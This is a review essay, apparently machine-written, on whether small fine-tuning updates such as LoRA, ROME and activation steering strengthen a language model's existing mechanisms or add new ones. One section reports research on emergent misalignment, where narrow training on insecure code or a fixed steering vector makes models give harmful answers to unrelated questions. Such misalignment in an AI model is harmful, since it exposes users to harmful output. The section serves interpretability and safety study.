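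The inserted fact is also less useful to the model than an ordinary one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, give the example of changing a French actress's mother tongue to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it does the same when the sentence ends in "is not". All nine editing methods they tested failed on negated sentences of this kind. It would be more accurate to say that these edits add an association between a name and a word. That is still new content, and it needs very little space. Meng and colleagues drew their false facts from 20,391 subjects, 749 answers and about 34 types of relation, so specifying one takes

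log₂(20,391) + log₂(749) + log₂(34) ≈ 29 bits

### More trained numbers, simpler tasks

A defender of reweighting can reply that none of these examples is comparable to the most striking results with language models. RoBERTa-Large needed about 200 trained numbers and Qwen2.5-7B only 13, whereas ROME needs 1,600 and the random transformers at least 90,000. Li and colleagues' pendulum network needed only four, but its task was far easier.

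The objection about numbers is strong for the 13-parameter update. That update also can only recombine each matrix's strongest channels, so it could not open a channel like the third one in the 3 by 3 example. The objection is much weaker for rank-one LoRA, which trains roughly 3 million numbers, far more than ROME uses to insert an association or the random transformers use to learn addition. Rank-one LoRA's success is therefore no reason to think its update was too small to build something new.

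The simplicity of the tasks matters more for information reuse than for reweighting. Adding numbers and matching brackets require no knowledge of the world, and the random transformers' poor results on stories suggest that a small update could not supply such knowledge. But a pretrained model already has this knowledge, and fine-tuning may only need to add something as simple as the one missing feature in Boursier and Flammarion's proof.

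These cases show that a small or low-rank update can create a new function. None of them shows a pretrained language model gaining a new mechanism from a dozen trained numbers, and reweighting remains a reasonable guess for updates that small.

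## What small updates do inside language models

Inspecting a model before and after fine-tuning is the most direct way to tell whether the update strengthened old mechanisms or added new ones. Most researchers who have done this studied LoRA adapters or full fine-tuning, so their results are only indirect evidence about updates as small as 13 numbers.

### Weak directions made stronger

At the end of the paper that introduced LoRA, Hu and colleagues compared an update with the matrix it modifies. They chose the query matrix in layer 48 of GPT-3, which attention heads use to decide which earlier tokens to read from. A rank-four update has four channels, each with an input direction and an output direction. If the columns of V are the input directions and the columns of U are the output directions, then UᵀWV measures how strongly the pretrained matrix W already connects them. Hu and colleagues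 divided the size of the update, ΔW, by the size of that existing connection:

amplification = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖UᵀWV‖ = 6.91 / 0.32 ≈ 21.6

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The paper gives the result as 21.5, presumably from unrounded values.

As a control, Hu and colleagues repeated the measurement of the pretrained matrix W with four random directions and got 0.02. This is the value expected by chance, because W has a total size of 61.95 and a width of 12,288, and 61.95 × 4 / 12,288 ≈ 0.02. W was about 16 times as active along the update's directions as along random ones, but the measurement was 21.67 along W's own four strongest channels. The researchers conclude that the update amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise.

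The figure of 0.32 leaves some doubt about this. It covers W's activity in all sixteen pairings of the four inputs with the four outputs, but the update strengthens only four of those pairings. If W was mostly active in the other twelve, the update largely created connections that W did not have. Even if W was active in the four strengthened pairings, connections this weak may never have affected an answer, like the entry of 0.01 in the 3 by 3 example.

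The amplification also depends heavily on the rank, falling to about 1.9 (3.57 / 1.90) with a rank-64 update. Yet the higher rank barely improved accuracy. When Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices, ranks 1 and 64 scored 73.4% and 73.5% at turning questions into database queries, and 91.3% and 91.4% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They infer that a few strongly amplified directions account for most of the benefit and that the others may be mostly noise. In support of this, the strongest direction of a rank-eight update overlapped considerably with that of a rank-64 update, while the weaker directions did not.

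This analysis tests reweighting only within a single matrix, and the amplification figures come from one layer of one model. The analysis can't show whether later layers already used the signals that the update strengthened.

### New directions among the strongest

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They split each weight matrix into channels before and after fine-tuning. For each of the ten strongest channels in the fine-tuned matrix, they measured the cosine similarity between its output direction and every output direction in the pretrained matrix. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a channel an intruder dimension if even its best match fell below a threshold.

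LoRA produced many intruder dimensions in RoBERTa-Base and in Llama models with 7 billion parameters, on tasks ranging from sentence classification to mathematics and programming. Full fine-tuning made small changes to the existing channels and almost never produced intruder dimensions among the ten strongest channels.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose an update writes to a direction that is an equal mixture of 100 pretrained output directions. Its cosine similarity with each of them is 1/√100 = 0.1, so Shuttleworth and colleagues would count it as an intruder once it was strong enough to enter the top ten. But the pretrained matrix could already write weakly to that direction through those 100 channels, so Hu and colleagues could count the same change as amplification. A full-rank square matrix can write to every direction, so any new direction an update adds is a new mixture of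 existing ones.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also varied the rank of the update from 1 to 64. RoBERTa-Base scored between 86.8% and 87.4% on MNLI across these ranks, compared with 87.5% after full fine-tuning. Intruder dimensions appeared consistently at ranks up to 16, but there were few or none at rank 64. We would expect the opposite trend if lower-rank updates stayed closer to the model's existing structure. One reason for the trend is that a rank-one update must put its whole change to a matrix into one channel, while full fine-tuning can spread the change over hundreds.

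To find out what the intruders do, they changed the strength of the strongest one in each matrix:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) × σ × u × vᵀ

Here u, v and σ are the intruder's output direction, input direction and strength. Setting λ to 1 leaves the intruder unchanged, and setting λ to 0 removes it. They measured accuracy on the task and forgetting, which is how much worse fine-tuning had made the model at predicting ordinary text. The table gives the percentage change in both measures for RoBERTa-Base.

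| Task and LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.1 | Forgetting, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, rank 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| MNLI, rank 8 | −0.2% | −14.5% | −5.1% | −24.7% |
| QQP, rank 1 | −0.4% | −28.9% | −8.6% | −35.5% |
| QQP, rank 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −3.3% | −52.0% |

Weakening the intruders by 30% undid part of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy. Weakening them by 90% reduced accuracy more, especially at rank one, where MNLI accuracy fell from about 87% to about 71%. The intruders therefore contribute to the task, but LoRA makes them stronger than the task requires. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened neighbouring pretrained channels of similar strength. Forgetting increased, and accuracy fell more steeply than when they weakened the intruders.

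The number of intruders depends heavily on the training settings. A higher learning rate produced more of them, and freezing LoRA's A matrix produced far fewer. The number of intruders had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. Adding a strong random vector to a pretrained matrix is enough to create an intruder, so an intruder does not necessarily indicate a new mechanism. The results are evidence against the idea that LoRA only adjusts the strengths of a matrix's existing channels, but they don't show whether the model as a whole performs a new computation.

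### A rank-one adapter for reasoning

A rank-one adapter passes a single number per token, so researchers can read its value at each token. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used such adapters to study what a model learns from training on long worked solutions. They added rank-one adapters to seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on 1,000 reasoning texts written by another model, DeepSeek R1. They compared the result with a model in which training could change every weight.

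| Test | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so the 73% is based on very few questions. The rank-one adapters were also trained with supervised fine-tuning, which had worked poorly with TinyLoRA's 13 or 120 numbers. But they had far more trainable numbers than that. Ward and colleagues say their adapters amount to at most 0.03% of a 32-billion-parameter model, which is nearly 10 million numbers.

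Each of the 448 adapters produces one number at every token. Ward and colleagues collected the passages that activated each adapter most strongly and had a language model describe what those passages had in common. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before checking a step. Another responded to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules.

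Ward and colleagues put neurons from the original model through the same procedure and found that they were about as likely as the adapters to have a clean interpretation. Only 22% of the adapters had one. The adapters responded more often than the neurons to mathematical symbols, answers and the language of reasoning. Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together, which yielded about 2,000 features, 62% of them cleanly interpretable. Much of the information in the adapters is apparently spread across several of them.

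Switching off all the adapters in the attention layers lowered performance, but the model still did better than the original. Switching off all those in the multilayer perceptrons was much more damaging, and on one of the three tests the model then did worse than it had before fine-tuning. This shows that the adapter has most of its effect in the multilayer perceptrons. Attempts to steer the model along individual adapter directions were inconclusive. They had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to keep writing "Wait".

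The direction that responds to "Wait" might copy a detector the original model already had, or training might have built a new one. The comparison with neurons can't distinguish these possibilities, because it shows that the adapters are about as easy to label as neurons but doesn't match any adapter with a particular neuron. Ward and colleagues suggest tracing the circuits that the adapters connect to, which would test whether training reused existing components. They studied only one model at rank one, so the experiment doesn't show how the signals would change with a larger update.

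### Telling two meanings apart

In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) ask whether LoRA creates new directions or reshapes old ones. They test models on deciding which meaning a word has in context, such as whether "bank" refers to a financial institution or the side of a river. A model can make this decision if its activations vary with the meaning along some direction, which they call a discriminative direction.

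One study combined behavioural tests, causal experiments and activation measurements, and found that LoRA creates new discriminative directions in the middle layers, at the token positions that matter most for the task. This would explain why the fine-tuned models do well on the kind of text they trained on but transfer poorly to other kinds. A version of LoRA that concentrated its capacity in those layers, along with two smaller changes, improved results on both kinds of text without a larger training budget. This suggests that the location matters, though the smaller changes may account for some of the improvement.

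This is evidence against the strictest form of reweighting, because the fine-tuned model makes a distinction at a place where the base model did not. But the base model may already have had the information needed to make it. An early layer might separate the two meanings of "bank" at the word itself, and fine-tuning might make the model copy the result to the position where it writes its answer. Information reuse would then hold, but the model would have a new connection, as with the missing link between the author and birthplace mechanisms. If no layer of the base model separated the meanings at any position, fine-tuning would have had to build the detector too.

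### Can a fixed push do the same work?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a useful test case because such a broad change in behaviour might seem to require a large change inside the model.

A rank-one adapter adds (a · x) × b to a layer's output, so the amount of b it adds depends on the activation x. Activation steering adds α × v, the same vector at the same strength for every text. If a · x is nearly constant, the adapter is nearly equivalent to steering. In that case, the adapter has not learned to detect anything, so the rest of the model must already contain whatever turns the added vector into a harmful answer.

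*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fixed vectors can produce emergent misalignment. Moderate strengths caused the most misalignment. At higher strengths the model's text became meaningless, so fewer harmful answers did not mean the model had recovered. In Qwen3.5-27B, injecting the vector at layers 24 and 25 caused almost no misalignment. A vector that directly favoured harmful words should also have worked at those layers, so the effect seems to depend on what later layers do with the signal.

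The paper also reports an experiment that varied how many dimensions of the steering vector were kept. Misalignment increased with the number of dimensions, and the paper concludes that the main harmful direction lies in a small subspace. That conclusion holds only if the increase levels off early, because a steady rise would mean the effect was spread over many dimensions.

These results favour component reuse, because steering leaves the model's weights unchanged. But an artificial vector, like the trained embeddings of the random transformers, can put the layers into a state that no text would produce, so the harmful behaviour may not come from a mechanism that the model uses on ordinary text. A researcher could test whether an adapter and a vector have the same effect by replacing a · x with its average and checking whether the answers stay the same.

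*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It induced misalignment by training either a single adapter or all of them, which varied the size of the update. In both cases the result was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper found little evidence of a stable internal signature of misalignment, which makes it hard to argue that fine-tuning switches on one particular existing mechanism.

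### The same attention heads, and some new recruits

Prakash and colleagues tested component reuse more directly with their box-tracking task. The model reads a list of what seven boxes contain, in the form "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and must complete "Box F contains the". They found 72 attention heads in the base model, Llama-7B, that together do this as well as the whole model. They then switched off all the other heads in three fine-tuned versions and measured how well the same 72 performed the task.

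| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with the original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Equally large random sets of heads scored 0 or 1%, so the multilayer perceptrons, which stayed on throughout, do not explain the result on their own. The original heads achieve at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, but this figure includes what Llama-7B could already do. The original heads account for 7 of the 16 points of accuracy that Goat-7B gained, or 44%. In FLoat-7B they account for 6 points, or 38% of the gain. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuits of these two models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original ones.

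The same groups of heads did the same jobs in all four models, and the additional heads in the arithmetic models had the same functions as the original ones. The circuit finds the position of the right object in the list, passes that position along, and then fetches the object there, rather than matching the label on the box. Prakash and colleagues confirmed this by copying activations from a prompt that asked about the third box into a prompt that asked about another one. The model then named the third object in the second prompt's list.

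A single step, fetching the object, also accounts for the gain. Llama-7B became as accurate as either arithmetic model when the output of that model's object-fetching heads was copied into it. Its later layers could therefore use the improved signal without being fine-tuned themselves.

Neither arithmetic model saw any boxes in its fine-tuning data, so the case for information reuse is very strong. The case for component reuse is nearly as strong. Reweighting is plausible but not established, because it is unclear how the roughly 100 additional heads came to be involved. They may have had the same function in Llama-7B but with effects too weak for the search to detect, or fine-tuning may have changed their function. The search also covered only attention heads, so it would have missed a new mechanism in the multilayer perceptrons.

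### Learning arithmetic the model could barely do

Llama-7B was already fairly good at tracking boxes. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that the base model did poorly. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B solved 18.3% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 300. Full fine-tuning raised this to 79.2%, and LoRA with a rank of only 2 raised it to 72.6%.

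Wang and colleagues treated the model as a network of components (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). At each stage of training, they estimated how much each edge affected the answer and kept the top 5% as the circuit. Most of the nodes stayed the same during fine-tuning, while the edges changed two to three times as much as the nodes. The new nodes were mainly in the middle and later layers, and the changed edges were mainly in the middle layers. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits by rewiring existing components.

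On this account, the claim of component reuse mostly holds and the claim of reweighting fails, as in the case of the author's birthplace. But the method exaggerates the contrast between nodes and edges. A node has many edges and leaves the circuit only when it has lost all of them, so edges will usually change more than nodes. The cut-off also makes an edge count as new if it rises from just outside the top 5% to just inside, although it existed all along and has only become stronger. Some of the apparent rewiring may therefore be reweighting.

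When Wang and colleagues altered the problems as a control, the search found similar circuits much more reliably in the pretrained and fine-tuned models than in a randomly initialised one. They also tested whether the changed edges could guide where to train. They gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers with the most changed edges, which raised accuracy on the same addition and subtraction problems to 82.7%. Choosing the five layers at random gave 77.5%, so the search had evidently found places where fine-tuning matters.

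In another experiment, the model solved two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. It got 0.9% right before training and up to 67.2% afterwards. Wang and colleagues merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division, then compared the result with the circuit for two-step problems. Of the 100 most important edges, 69 were in both. The two original arithmetic circuits shared 51 with each other, so the merged circuit is only a moderately better match. Among the top 1,000 edges, only 470 were in both. Many of the important edges for two-step problems could be new, or they could be old ones that neither simpler task used much.

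Full fine-tuning and LoRA changed circuits in similar ways, while IA3, which trains fewer parameters than LoRA, changed them less. This fits the idea that small updates keep more of the old circuit. But unless the models reached the same accuracy, the smaller change may only mean that the IA3 model learned less.

### Fine-tuning by turning existing parts up or down

Another approach is to allow nothing except reweighting and see how far training gets. A proposal from 2026 does this by first splitting each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

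W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Every multiplier s starts at 1, and fine-tuning changes only the multipliers. Singular value decomposition also gives a sum of this kind, but its channels need not correspond to anything the model does. The new method looks for subcomponents that the model uses separately, so most of them can be turned off on any given text without much effect on the output. Many of these subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text.

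The first trial was an attempt to destroy a very small language model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The model had 67 million parameters, and one subcomponent, in an attention layer, seemed to respond specifically to German. Training that subcomponent's single multiplier on about four German tokens was enough to reduce the model's predictions in German to chance, with little damage to its English. Rank-one and rank-four LoRA adapters needed about 32 tokens to do as well. The comparison favours the single multiplier, because splitting up the model and labelling its parts had already used a large amount of German text.

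The two methods also had different side effects. The training objective protected only English, and LoRA usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well. The single multiplier left French and Spanish almost intact but harmed Italian, apparently because the subcomponent was less specific to German than its label suggested. An earlier version that trained 16 multipliers was less selective, since most of those subcomponents responded to foreign languages in general. LoRA outperformed that version once it had enough German text to train on.

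This is the most literal test of reweighting so far, and it shows that changing the strength of one existing part can remove an ability. But removing an ability is much easier than improving one, because damaging any necessary part is enough. The best solution also made the multiplier negative, which reversed the subcomponent's effect instead of just removing it. A reversal is only loosely a change in strength.

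A harder test would train multipliers on a task where fine-tuning brings a large gain, such as school mathematics, and compare them with a LoRA adapter that has the same number of trained parameters. If the multipliers achieved the same gain, reweighting would be enough for that task, although ordinary fine-tuning might still produce the gain in another way. If they fell well short, the task would probably need connections that the subcomponents did not provide.

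### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the number of directions in which training can move while holding the score fixed and checking whether the same components carry out the task. Shuttleworth and colleagues come close, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 64 at similar accuracy, but they examined weights, not circuits. Prakash and colleagues examined circuits in two models with the same fine-tuning data and the same 82% accuracy, one trained with LoRA and the other without. The original heads did almost equally well in both. This is encouraging for component reuse, but the study compares only two update sizes, and even the smaller update contained far more than 200 numbers.

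The full experiment would start from one base model and one task that the model can already do to some extent, so that there is a circuit to compare. The researcher would fine-tune the model in random subspaces of, for example, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 dimensions, and also without any restriction. They would need to use several different subspaces of each size and train every model to the same score. They would then find the components each model relies on and copy their activations to and from the base model.

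If all the models relied on the base model's heads in their old roles, component reuse would occur at both low and high intrinsic dimension, so we could infer little about mechanisms from intrinsic dimension. It would be informative if the smallest updates kept the old circuit while larger ones brought in new components. If models trained in different subspaces of the same size relied on different components, that would favour the explanation that good solutions are common.

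If the score is held fixed, it can be no higher than the smallest update can reach, so the researcher would have to stop training the larger updates before they had finished learning. As in Boursier and Flammarion's network, stopping early could make the larger updates look more like reweighting than they would eventually be. The researcher would therefore also need to train each model past the shared score and search again for new components at the end.
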